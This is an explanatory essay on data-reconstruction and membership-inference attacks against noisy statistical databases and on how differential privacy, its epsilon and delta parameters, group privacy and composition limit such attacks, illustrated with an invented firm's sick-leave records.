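Denning found that an analyst can average away much of the random error, or noise, in a curator's answers. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim asked how large the errors must be to prevent reconstruction if an analyst may ask many questions, whatever method the curator uses to produce the errors.

In their model, the database is a list of n secret bits, one for each person, such as the 1s and 0s that record who took sick leave at the invented firm. A query picks out a subset of the people, and the curator reports how many of them have a 1, with an error of at most E. The analyst carries out a reconstruction attack if she recovers most of the bits from these answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) stresses that she need not name anyone and selects people only by characteristics she already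 knows, as "Engineering and under 40" selects Ahmed and Costa. *Reconstruction Attacks*, a set of lecture slides by Ullman (2017), puts the number of yes-or-no characteristics needed to express any subset at log₂(2n). For a million people that is 21, provided no two people match on all of them.

### Every subset

Suppose the analyst has answers for all 2ⁿ subsets. She looks for a list of n bits whose count for every subset is within E of the curator's answer. At least one such list exists, because the true list meets this condition. Dinur and Nissim proved that any such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

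The proof starts with the people who have a 1 in the analyst's list but a 0 in reality. The analyst does not know who they are, but she has asked about every subset, so the curator has answered a query about this one. The true count for this subset is 0, and the count in her list is the size of the subset. Both counts are within E of the curator's answer, so the subset contains at most 2E people. The same argument applies to the people who have a 0 in her list but a 1 in reality, so the list contains at most 4E errors in all.

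As before, Costa and Dubois are the only two of the four engineers who took sick leave. The curator adds ½ to a count of 0 and subtracts ½ from every other count. The analyst knows only that no answer is off by more than ½. If she asks about one person at a time, the answer is always ½ and she learns nothing, but asking about pairs is more useful.

| Pair | True count | Answer | Counts that fit |
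|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Dubois | 2 | 1.5 | 1 or 2 |
| Ahmed and Brandt | 0 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Ahmed and Costa | 1 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Ahmed and Dubois | 1 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Brandt and Costa | 1 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| Brandt and Dubois | 1 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

At least one of Costa and Dubois took leave. If Ahmed had taken leave too, he and that colleague would form a pair with a count of 2, which the table rules out. So Ahmed did not take leave, and by the same reasoning neither did Brandt. The analyst cannot tell, even from the larger groups, whether Costa, Dubois or both took leave. Each of the three remaining lists has at most one error, fewer than the two the theorem allows.

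With an error of 5 per cent of n, the analyst gets at least 80 per cent of the bits right, but for 1,000 people she would have to ask 2^1,000 questions, which nobody can do. The result still matters for published data. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar report in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (2007) that research statisticians often plead for a "noisy table", a distorted copy of the data that would accurately answer questions nobody has thought of yet. Anyone with such a table could compute the answer for every subset without asking the curator. If all those answers were accurate to within a small fraction of n, the table would determine most of the secret bits.

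### A modest number of random subsets

Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical, but the analyst needs more accurate answers.

1. She chooses random subsets by tossing a coin for each person, and asks the curator about each subset.
2. She replaces each secret bit with an unknown that may take any value from 0 to 1. She then uses linear programming, a standard method for problems made up of linear inequalities, to find values whose total over each subset is within E of the answer.
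3. She rounds each value to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

Allowing fractions makes the attack faster, because a computer can solve a linear program in polynomial time, whereas a search through lists of whole bits can take 2ⁿ steps. The original attack used on the order of n log² n queries, and later versions need only a constant multiple of n.

So few queries suffice because a list with many errors is very unlikely to fit all the answers. Take 10,000 people, errors of at most 5, and a list that is wrong about 1,000 of them. About half of those 1,000 fall into any random subset, where the false 1s and the false 0s partly cancel. The count from the list therefore differs from the true count by a random amount, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2, or about 16. The list fits the curator's answer only if the difference is at most 10, which happens slightly less than half the time. The chance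 that it fits the answers for 20,000 random subsets is below 1 in 2^20,000. Since there are only 2^10,000 possible lists, almost certainly no list with 1,000 or more errors fits them all. So the analyst can recover over 90 per cent of the bits from counts that are off by up to 5 in groups of about 5,000. The proof for fractional values takes more work, but *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives an upper bound on the number of wrong bits that is proportional to E².

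The same calculation shows why the attack stops working when E reaches √n, which is 100 here. A list then fits an answer if its count is within 200 of the true count. If half the bits are 1, even a list that is wrong about all 10,000 people gives a count on a random subset that is typically off by only about 50, so random subsets hardly ever rule it out.

An analyst can overcome more noise with more queries. According to Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, an analyst who asks about m random subsets, with m anywhere from 1.1n to 2ⁿ, can reconstruct the database if the error is at most

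c√(n log(m/n)),

where c is a small constant. With m close to n this is the √n limit, and with m = 2ⁿ it is a fixed fraction of n, as in the exhaustive attack. The computation can take exponential time.

### When noise is enough

Dinur and Nissim also showed that a curator can protect the bits with noise only slightly above √n. If the bits are as random as coin tosses, the curator can answer each query with half the size of the group, giving the true count only when that answer would be off by more than E. With n = 10,000 and E = 300, this exception almost never arises, because the true count rarely differs from half the group's size by more than 100 or 150. An analyst who asked a million questions chosen in advance would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of ever triggering it, and otherwise would learn nothing she could not have worked out alone. The √n limit is therefore nearly exact, but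 this method protects the bits only by giving answers that are useless to the analyst.

Their result for analysts with limited time is more encouraging. If the analyst can make at most T queries, the curator can protect a random database with independent noise of about √T, apart from logarithmic factors. As in Denning's calculation, averaging T answers reduces noise of √T to about 1. A single bit changes a count by at most 1, so noise slightly above √T hides it.

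A hospital with a million patients could answer 10,000 queries with noise of roughly 100 times a logarithmic factor. Without a limit on queries, it would need noise of more than √n, or 1,000. If the patients are a sample from a larger population, a count of half of them already has a sampling error of about 500. So when the database is large and the number of queries is limited, the statistics can remain useful despite the noise. In later privacy mechanisms, too, the curator adds more noise the more queries she answers.

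### Fewer queries and wilder errors

Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, replaced the random subsets with n fixed queries and the linear program with a much faster calculation. Each query gives every person a weight of +1 or −1, and the analyst can build it from ordinary counts. For the four engineers, the weights are:

(1, 1, 1, 1)

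(1, −1, 1, −1)

(1, 1, −1, −1)

(1, −1, −1, 1)

In the order Ahmed, Brandt, Costa, Dubois, the secret bits are 0, 0, 1, 1, so the true answers are 2, 0, −2 and 0. Suppose the curator reports 2.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. To estimate Ahmed's bit, the analyst multiplies each answer by his weight in that query, adds up the results and divides by 4:

(2.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25.

The same calculation gives 0.25 for Brandt, 1.25 for Costa and 0.75 for Dubois. After rounding, all four bits are correct.

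The method works because the rows of weights are at right angles to one another, so the sum of the squared errors in the n estimates equals the sum of the squared errors in the n answers, divided by n. This is at most E². Rounding gives the wrong bit only if an estimate is off by at least ½, so each wrong bit adds at least ¼ to the sum for the estimates. The analyst therefore gets at most 4E² bits wrong, or 16E² if she has to build the queries from ordinary counts. For a database of 4,096 people and answers off by at most 4, the second bound is 256 wrong bits, about 6 per cent. The calculation takes time proportional to n log n, whereas the worst-case bound for Dinur and Nissim's linear program grows as n⁵ log⁴ n.

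Dwork, McSherry and Talwar studied a curator who instead gives arbitrarily false answers to a fraction ρ of the queries and keeps the error on the others below E. In their attack, each person's weight in a query is a random number from a normal distribution. There may be no list that fits all the answers, so the analyst uses linear programming to find the values that minimise the sum of the absolute gaps between their weighted totals and the answers. If ρ is below about 0.239, she can use a constant multiple of n queries to recover all but a number of bits proportional to E².

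This number comes from comparing the true list with a false one that the curator wants the analyst to find. The two lists give different totals for each query. The curator's best plan is to give the false list's answers to the queries where the totals differ most. The false list fits better than the truth if these queries make up more than half the sum of all the differences, ignoring signs. The differences follow a normal distribution, so the largest 23.9 per cent of them make up half the sum. A curator who falsifies a larger share of the answers can make the linear program return any list she likes.

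The curator can block the attack at the 0.239 limit only if she sees the queries before she decides which answers to falsify. If she decides in advance, the attack works as long as she falsifies less than half of them. If her errors are also random and equally likely to be too high or too low, it works even when almost all the answers are wildly wrong. Most curators who add noise do it in this symmetric way, so the 0.239 limit doesn't protect them.

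Dwork, McSherry and Talwar also give an exponential-time attack that works if just over half the answers are accurate. No attack can work at exactly half, because the curator could answer half the queries from the real database and half from a copy with every 0 and 1 swapped, and the analyst could not tell which is real. But even if only a tenth of the answers are accurate, an analyst with unlimited computing time can narrow the database down to ten candidates, one of which is nearly right.

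In all these attacks, the analyst learns almost nothing until she has asked on the order of n questions. Dwork and Yekhanin found another attack that targets one person and takes the same number of queries whatever the size of the database. Each person's weight in a query is a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and the analyst keeps only the remainder of each answer after division by p. A query with a weight of (p − 1)/2 for the target and 0 for everyone else would reveal the target's bit, since the true answer is 0 if the bit is 0 and (p − 1)/2 if it is 1. But the curator might falsify that answer, so she draws a random quadratic curve through this query and asks about p − 1 other points on it. The true answers along the curve also follow a quadratic, and if just over half of the answers she receives are nearly right, she can find that quadratic by trying every possibility.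 Its value at the original query reveals the bit.

If 60 per cent of the answers are accurate to within 1, p = 2,003 is large enough, so the analyst asks 2,002 questions. She gets the bit right at least three times out of four, and can repeat the attack to be surer. Dwork and Yekhanin admit that the errors in the good answers must be far smaller than the largest weight. The attack does not cover a curator who flips the target's bit and then answers every question truthfully from the altered data, because the flip can change an answer by as much as 2,002.

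### The fundamental law

Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook on differential privacy summarizes these results as a "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery", which *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* states as "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." The law is informal, but each of the following theorems defines "overly accurate" and "too many" exactly.

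| Attack | Queries | Accuracy the analyst needs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 2ⁿ | Every error a small fraction of n | Exponential |
| Random subsets, linear program | Multiple of n | Every error well below √n | Polynomial |
| Fixed weights of +1 and −1 | n | Every error well below √n | About n log n |
| Normal weights, linear program | Multiple of n | Errors well below √n on over 76.1 per cent of answers | Polynomial |
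| Random weights of +1 and −1, full search | Multiple of n | Errors well below √n on just over half | Exponential |
| Quadratic curve | Fixed number per person | Very small errors on just over half | Does not depend on n |

The attacks work for every possible list of secret bits, so the analyst learns facts about these particular people and isn't merely exploiting a general pattern, such as older employees taking more sick leave. Researchers have since used related methods on census tables and a commercial database system.

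The theorems do not show that reconstruction is possible when a curator answers only a few questions about a large database, or adds noise well above √n to a moderate number of answers.

The noise needed also depends on the kind of question. Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe a general test, under which reconstruction is possible if changing many people's bits always changes the true answer to at least one query by more than 2E. Otherwise, two very different databases can fit the same answers, and no analyst can reliably tell them apart. Counts of sick leave by department fail this test, because swapping the bits of two people in the same department changes no count. Counts of everyone below a given age also fail, because swapping the bits of two people adjacent in age changes each count by at most 1. For such queries, a curator can provide strong privacy with noise far below √n. But many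 ordinary statistics pass the test, including counts of people who share several characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, and even published regression coefficients can reveal enough for reconstruction.

The remaining limit is that the basic model assumes the analyst knows everything about the people except their secret bits, which Adam and Wortmann would have considered rare. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar point out that she needs less knowledge than this. A hash function turns each record's characteristics into a number that looks random, and she can define her groups by these numbers without knowing whose they are. She then recovers a secret bit for each number. If she later learns Costa's characteristics, she can calculate Costa's number and look up the bit.

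### What counts as reconstruction?

Success is easy to define when an attacker is reconstructing secret bits. Dwork, Smith and colleagues call a mechanism blatantly non-private if an attacker can recover at least nine-tenths of the bits from its output, whatever the bits are. Success is harder to define if the data are photographs or documents and the output is a trained AI model. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, doubt that a single definition can cover every case.

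Suppose an attacker claims to have recovered a picture from a collection and produces the Mona Lisa. If every large collection of images contains the Mona Lisa, he could have done this without seeing anything released about the collection. Earlier definitions of reconstruction therefore compared an attacker with the best blind guess. But if half the pictures in each collection are copies of the Mona Lisa and half are private photographs, the blind guess succeeds almost every time, so even an attacker who recovers a private photograph cannot do noticeably better.

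An obvious repair is to count a guess only if its chance of being right on a fresh database from the same source is below some cut-off. This handles the Mona Lisa example but not random bits, because any guess about a single random bit has a 50 per cent chance of being right on a fresh database. If the cut-off is below 50 per cent, no guess counts and every mechanism passes as safe. If it is higher, every guess counts, and a mechanism can pass only if the definition tolerates attackers who succeed half the time.

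Cohen and colleagues instead make each attacker his own baseline, in a definition they call Narcissus resiliency. Let S be the real dataset and T a fresh one from the same source. The attacker sees the output M(S) and produces a guess z, and R(S, z) = 1 means that z counts as a valid reconstruction of S. The mechanism is resilient if, for every attacker,

Pr[R(S, z) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(T, z) = 1] + δ.

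Here ε and δ are small numbers that set how much better the attacker may do on the real data. An attacker who outputs the Mona Lisa succeeds equally often against S and T, so reproducing it is not evidence of an attack. A private photograph from S almost never appears in T, so an attacker who recovers one often enough breaks the condition. Dinur and Nissim's attack also breaks it, because the analyst's list matches most of the real bits but would match only about half the bits of a fresh random database.

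This definition applies to a mechanism and a source of data. An outsider who attacks a finished AI model usually has only that one model, and has to show that it contains a particular text. Cohen and colleagues compare the length of the program that extracts the text from the model with the text's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the text without the model. A program that ignores the model can't be shorter than this, whether it contains the whole text or uses a few words of code to print "34" a thousand times. If the Kolmogorov complexity is 50,000 characters and the attacker extracts the text with a program of 2,000, their quality score is 1 − 2,000/50,000 = 0.96.

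No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The attacker can show that many compression programs fail to shrink the text much, but all of them may miss a hidden pattern. So there is no sure way to check whether an extraction meets the definition of a convincing one.

### Tracing one person

A curator can prevent reconstruction without protecting everyone's privacy. Suppose she picks half the people at random, publishes their complete records and deletes the rest. Everyone in the published half loses all privacy. But an analyst can read only that half of the secret bits and guess about half of the others correctly, which recovers about three-quarters of the total. The published half also gives answers accurate to within 5 per cent for a very large number of queries.

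In a tracing attack, also called membership inference, the analyst tries only to learn whether a particular person's record is in the database. That alone can be harmful if the database lists the patients of an abortion clinic or the participants in a drug trial. Cohen and colleagues consider tracing weaker than reconstruction because the analyst must already have the person's data. But tracing works at noise levels that would prevent reconstruction.

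In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that they could tell from published genetic averages whether a person had taken part in a study, if they had that person's DNA and the averages for the general population. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then changed who could see such statistics. Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe a version that works even when the averages are very noisy. Each person has d attributes coded as +1 or −1, and the curator publishes an approximate average q̂ⱼ for each attribute j. The analyst has the data y of her target and the data z of one random member of the population. She calculates

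(y₁q̂₁ + … + y_d q̂_d) − (z₁q̂₁ + … + z_d q̂_d),

and concludes that the target is in the database if the result is above a threshold.

If the target is not in the database, y and z both come from people outside it, and the two sums differ only by chance, typically by at most about √d. If the target is one of the n people in the database, her data pulled each average towards her own value by about 1/n. Over d attributes this adds up to about d/n, which exceeds √d once d is larger than n². In a study of 200 people with 500,000 genetic markers, d/n is 2,500 and √d is about 700.

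This pull remains when noise is added. Suppose each published average may be off by almost ½ on the scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to miscounting nearly a quarter of the people. If everyone has a +1, the published average must be above ½, and if everyone has a −1, it must be below −½. Changing all n people from +1 to −1, one at a time, therefore lowers the published average by more than 1 in total, or more than 1/n per person on average. The full proof also requires that the true averages vary enough across attributes and that the curator cannot guess them in advance.

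With this much noise, the analyst may be able to trace only a few people. If the average error is α and she has more data about the general population, she needs about α²n² attributes and can trace about 1/α² people out of n. With α = 0.05, that is about 400 people. A curator who published the records of 400 random people would achieve roughly the same accuracy and expose the same number, so added noise is no safer by this measure. It can be less safe if the published averages depend only on the true averages, so that the curator treats everyone alike. The analyst can then trace nearly everyone when d is large enough, even with errors of up to ½.

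To prevent tracing, the curator has to make her output look nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the database. Differential privacy defines this requirement formally. Dwork, Smith and colleagues show that a curator can satisfy it with about as much noise as she would need to stop these attacks.

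## What does a privacy budget measure?

A mechanism is the randomised procedure that turns private data into what the analyst sees, such as counting the people who took sick leave and adding noise to the total. In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed to judge a mechanism by how much its output can depend on any one person. Two databases are neighbours if they differ only in one person's data. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

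Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

For any set of outcomes, the mechanism is at most e^ε times as likely to produce an outcome in that set from one database as from its neighbour. This limit applies in both directions because either database can be x. A privacy budget is a cap on ε, so it also caps the factor e^ε, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,026 for ε = 10.

The outcomes include anything that someone does because of the output. Suppose an insurer sees only the firm's published statistics and would have a 2 per cent chance of raising Costa's premium if her record showed no sick leave. If her record shows sick leave, the chance is at most 2.2 per cent at ε = 0.1 and 5.4 per cent at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the inequality sets no limit, because 2 per cent times 22,026 is more than 100 per cent.

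Exact answers break the rule for every ε. If two engineers took sick leave, a curator who gives exact counts reports 2 with certainty. If Costa's entry changes from 1 to 0, the probability of reporting 2 falls from 1 to zero, and no multiple of zero reaches 1. Audit Expert therefore does not satisfy the definition, however many questions it refuses, because it answers the others exactly.

### Randomised response and Laplace noise

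Survey researchers have used randomised response since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A "yes" is then exactly e^ε times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. With ε = 1, people tell the truth about 73 per cent of the time. In an example from the lecture notes *Privacy in Statistics and Machine Learning Lecture 4*, people roll a die, tell the truth on 1 to 4, and give the opposite answer on 5 or 6. The truth is twice as likely as a lie, so ε = ln 2, or about 0.69.

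An analyst can still estimate the total. Suppose 2,000 of a firm's 10,000 employees took sick leave and ε = 1. On average, 1,462 of the 2,000 say yes truthfully and 2,152 of the other 8,000 say yes falsely, which makes 3,614. If nobody had taken leave, there would have been about 2,689 false yeses. Each person who did take leave raises the expected number by 0.462, the difference between a 73.1 and a 26.9 per cent chance of saying yes. The estimate is therefore

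(3,614 − 2,689)/0.462 ≈ 2,000,

with a typical error of about 96 people.

In this survey nobody has to trust a curator, because each person adds the noise. A trusted curator can be far more accurate with the same ε, because she adds noise only once, to the total. Dwork and colleagues take the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has density

(1/2λ) × e^(−|y|/λ)

at y. Small errors are the most likely, and λ sets how far the noise spreads. To choose λ, the curator needs the sensitivity of the query, S(f), which is the most that its true answer can change between any two neighbouring databases. One person can change a count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. The curator then sets λ = S(f)/ε.

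Suppose she uses ε = 1 to report how many of the four engineers took sick leave. The true count is 2, and it would be 1 if Costa had not taken any. If the noisy answer is 2.6, the noise is 0.6 if Costa took leave and 1.6 if not, so the answer is e^(−0.6)/e^(−1.6) = e times as likely if Costa took leave. An answer of 1.5 is equally likely either way, so it gives the analyst no information about Costa. For any reported value, the distances to the two possible true answers differ by at most S(f), so the ratio of the densities is at most e^(S(f)/λ), which equals e^ε.

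The typical error is √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1, compared with 96 for randomised response. The √2/ε error doesn't depend on how many people are in the database. An error of 1.4 would make most counts unreliable in a firm of ten, but would hardly matter in a hospital with a million patients.

Salary totals need more noise. If the curator treats every salary above 100,000 as 100,000, one person can change the total by up to 100,000. At ε = 1 the typical error is then about 141,000, which is too large for a useful answer from the staff database, where the payroll is 588,000. For a firm with 10,000 employees on the same average pay, the same error is 0.02 per cent of the payroll. The curator has to set this ceiling in advance, because the highest salary in the records is private.

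Even a large table can need little noise. In a table of headcounts by department, each person appears in only one cell, so removing Costa changes one count by 1, whether the firm has three departments or three hundred. If neighbouring databases can instead differ in the contents of one record, Costa might move to Sales, which changes two counts. The 2006 paper defined neighbours in this second way, while the journal version, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), defines them by adding or removing a record. Changing a record is the same as removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing records becomes one of 2ε for changing them. Two published values of ε may therefore differ by a factor of two only because they use different definitions of a neighbour.

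### How certain can an adversary become?

Suppose an adversary knows every record in the database except whether Costa took sick leave. When he sees the output, Bayes' rule tells him how to revise his odds that she did:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × Pr[output if she did]/Pr[output if she did not].

Differential privacy keeps the last ratio at or below e^ε. If he started with even odds, his confidence that she took leave can rise to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Randomised response gives a truthful answer with this same probability, so a "yes" from Costa would raise his confidence to exactly that limit.

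| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence from 50 per cent | Highest confidence from 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The bound also holds for a less informed adversary if he thinks Costa's record is unrelated to the others. If he believes that an infection spread through Engineering, her colleagues' records are evidence about her, and the count may shift his beliefs by more than the limit in the table. Dwork and colleagues note that any guarantee about how much an adversary's beliefs change needs an assumption like this. Without that assumption, the guarantee still limits what Costa's own record contributes, so he would have reached nearly the same conclusion if the curator had held a different record for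 her.

Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, put the limit in terms of the adversary's mistakes. Suppose he must decide from the output whether Costa took leave. Let F be the probability that he says she did when she did not, and let D be the probability that he misses it when she did. The definition is equivalent to two inequalities:

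F + e^ε × D ≥ 1 and e^ε × F + D ≥ 1.

If ε = 1 and he accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation, he can detect real sick leave at most 13.6 per cent of the time. At ε = 10, that limit rises to 99.996 per cent.

### The failure allowance

Many mechanisms satisfy only a looser condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The extra term, δ, allows for rare outcomes that exceed the e^ε limit. Suppose the curator wants to list the departments in a firm's records, and the firm has only one lawyer. Without his record, "Legal" could never appear in the list, so the strict definition forbids it from appearing with his record too. The looser definition lets it appear with probability up to δ. The curator can add noise to each department's headcount and list only the departments whose noisy counts exceed a high threshold, so large departments nearly always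 appear and a department of one almost never does.

A δ as large as 1/n, where n is the number of people in the database, can permit serious harm. A curator who picks one person at random and publishes their whole record satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. In a database of a million people, a δ of one in a million would let her fully expose one person every time. Dwork and colleagues call this a "lottery" philosophy and find it unpalatable. The strict definition rules out this scheme for every finite ε, because a record that is not in the database has no chance of being published. To rule it out under the looser definition, δ must be much smaller than 1/n.

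Near and Darais (2023), in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advise designers to avoid (ε, δ) where possible in favor of newer variants of differential privacy that do not permit such a total failure. Guarantees under these variants are still usually converted into a pair of ε and δ for comparison. The resulting ε depends on the chosen δ, so a vendor who reports ε without δ has made an incomplete claim. In one of the draft's examples, the same guarantee gives ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

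### Later computation and outside knowledge

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by computing something from the output. Let g be any fixed calculation that an analyst performs on it, and let T be all the outputs that g turns into a result in S. The result falls in S exactly when the output falls in T, so

Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] = e^ε × Pr[g(M(x′)) ∈ S].

If g makes random choices, the inequality holds for each set of choices and therefore on average. The same argument works with δ. Researchers call g post-processing. The proof doesn't limit how complex g is or how long it runs, so it covers linear programs, AI models and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

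It also covers outside knowledge. Ito could work out Jensen's salary by subtracting his own from an exact total. If the curator adds Laplace noise to the total, the same subtraction gives him Jensen's salary plus all of the noise. The subtraction is another g, so the curator no longer has to guess what each analyst knows, as she did when she audited queries.

The curator can use post-processing too. She can round a noisy count to a whole number or replace a negative count with zero without further privacy loss, though replacing every negative count makes small groups look slightly larger on average. But she must not compare the noisy count with the true one and draw new noise if the error looks too big. That uses the private data again, and could make some answers possible in one database and impossible in its neighbour.

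### One person, twenty documents

A privacy guarantee for one person implies a weaker guarantee for a group, which researchers call group privacy. Suppose two databases differ in the records of k people. Changing one record at a time turns one database into the other, and each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. After k changes, the factor is at most e^(kε). A mechanism with ε = 0.1 for each person therefore has ε = 1 for any group of ten.

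It also shows why ε cannot be as small as the chance of breaking a good cipher. With ε = 0.01, even replacing all ten records in the staff database would change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. The curator would give almost the same answers whichever ten people were in the database, so the answers would be useless. For n people, ε has to be at least around 1/n before anyone can learn much about the group. With a million people and ε = 0.1, nε is 100,000, so this limit does not prevent accurate statistics.

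The same calculation applies when one person contributes several records. So far, neighbouring databases have differed in one person's data, but the curator can choose to protect a smaller unit, such as a single purchase or document. Near and Darais describe a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. A mechanism that protects single purchases makes it hard to tell whether the customer bought one latte more or less. An adversary who knows everyone else's purchases may still be able to tell whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Those cases are more than 170 purchases apart, so even with ε = 0.1 per purchase, the probability of an outcome may differ between them by a factor of more than e^17, about 24 million.

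Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, found a similar problem in AI systems that look up private documents before they answer a question. The five systems in the survey all protect documents rather than people. If a patient has twenty documents and ε is 10 for each, group privacy gives a bound of only 200 for the patient. The factor e^200 has 87 digits. With a δ the position is worse. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴, two documents give a combined allowance of

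10⁻⁴ × (1 + e^10) ≈ 2.2,

and since no probability exceeds 1, an allowance of 2.2 permits anything. These are upper bounds, as Zhang stresses, and a closer analysis of a particular system might find less leakage. But a designer can calculate even the upper bound only if she knows the most documents any patient can have. One common test set treats each conversation between a patient and a doctor as a document, and the papers that use it do not report how many conversations belong to the same patient.

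Costa would face the same difficulty with the three problems she brought to a solver. A budget of ε = 1 per message limits what the solver can learn from any one message. For the three together the limit is 3, which would allow someone who thought a claim about her was as likely true as false to become 95 per cent confident of it. If she sent a message every day for a year, the limit would be 365. A budget of ε = 1 per person would cover all her messages, but each would need far more noise.

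Some curators try to combine the two. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a release that protects single actions but sets the noise so that 99 per cent of users also get a stated ε for all their actions. The most active 1 per cent get less protection. If the curator adds many inactive users to the data, more of the active users fall into that 1 per cent, so the guarantee weakens even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Other releases protect what a person contributes within a fixed period, and the limit on total privacy loss grows with each further period.

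### How large may ε be?

Dwork and colleagues described ε as "a parameter chosen by policy". A curator can set it by deciding how far an adversary's beliefs may rise. Suppose an adversary whose belief starts at 1 per cent must never exceed 5 per cent, and one whose belief starts at 50 per cent must never exceed 60 per cent. The first condition lets the odds grow from 1/99 to 1/19, a factor of 5.2, so ε may be as large as 1.65. The second lets the odds grow only from 1 to 1.5, so ε must be at most 0.41 to meet both conditions.

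According to Near and Darais's draft, current consensus holds that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Near and Darais warn that values near the top of this range may sometimes give meaningful privacy but do not always do so in experiments. They list the choice of ε as an open question. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), commenting on the draft, wrote that the quick move from theory to practice had exposed many open questions about how to use differential privacy effectively. NIST published the final guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in March 2025. Co-author Gary Howarth said in NIST's announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

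The two mechanisms above show why people distrust large values of ε. At ε = 10, both meet their budget but hide almost nothing. In randomised response, only about one answer in 22,000 is false, and a count with Laplace noise rounds to the true count more than 99 per cent of the time.

The privacy budget ε describes the worst case over all databases, all outputs and adversaries who may know every other record, though real attackers tend to know less. Some mechanisms rarely come close to this worst case, and designers of complicated mechanisms may be able to prove only a loose bound. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which examines the settings of the 2020 US census, calls it a mistake to think that a single coarse number is the only possible guarantee. It derives separate guarantees for different kinds of inference, so a large overall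 ε may come with a tighter limit on what an attacker can learn about a particular characteristic.

That defence is reasonable when a mechanism's designers have done the extra analysis. It does not help someone who knows only that ε is 10, because that value is consistent with both a mechanism that leaks very little and a survey in which almost everyone tells the truth. The definition itself protects Costa at ε = 1, but her protection at ε = 10 depends on the details of the mechanism and on what the attacker does not know.

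## How do the costs of many answers add up?

An analyst learns little about Costa from one noisy count but can collect many. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's health care and can see how many of them are receiving prenatal care. If the number rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving that care. Noise in each count hides the change, but the employer may see a new count every week. The curator needs to know the total privacy loss from all the counts.

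The basic unit of this calculation is the privacy loss. For an output y and two neighbouring databases x and x′, it is

L(y) = ln(Pr[M(x) = y]/Pr[M(x′) = y]),

with densities in place of probabilities if the noise is continuous. A positive loss means that y is evidence for x, and a negative loss means that it is evidence for x′. In the earlier count of engineers on sick leave at ε = 1, if x is the database in which Costa took leave, an answer of 2.6 has a loss of 1 and an answer of 0.4 has a loss of −1. An adversary who sees y multiplies his odds that she took leave by e^L.

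A mechanism is ε-differentially private if the loss always lies between −ε and ε. The loss captures everything the adversary can use to tell x from x′, because no test separates them better than one that compares the loss with a threshold (the Neyman–Pearson lemma).

### Basic composition

Suppose the curator answers k questions with fresh noise each time. The probability of the whole series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities, so the logarithms add:

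L(y₁, …, y_k) = L₁(y₁) + … + L_k(y_k) ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_k.

This rule, called basic composition, also holds if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Given the first answer, she chooses her second question in the same way whether the data are x or x′, because that answer is all she has seen of the data. Her choice therefore cancels out of the ratio, leaving the ratio for the second mechanism, which is at most e^(ε₂). The same argument covers every later question.

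The failure allowances, δ, also add, so k answers that each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy together satisfy (kε, kδ)-differential privacy. A curator who allows δ = 10⁻⁶ for each of 1,000 answers has a total δ of 10⁻³.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, describe composition as a game that gives the adversary more freedom. Before each answer, he chooses two neighbouring databases, a question and a mechanism. He then has to work out whether the answers all came from the first database in each pair or all from the second. The sum of the costs still limits what he can learn. Because he may choose new databases in every round, the rule covers a payroll that changes each month and the separate records about Costa at her employer, her hospital and her bank.

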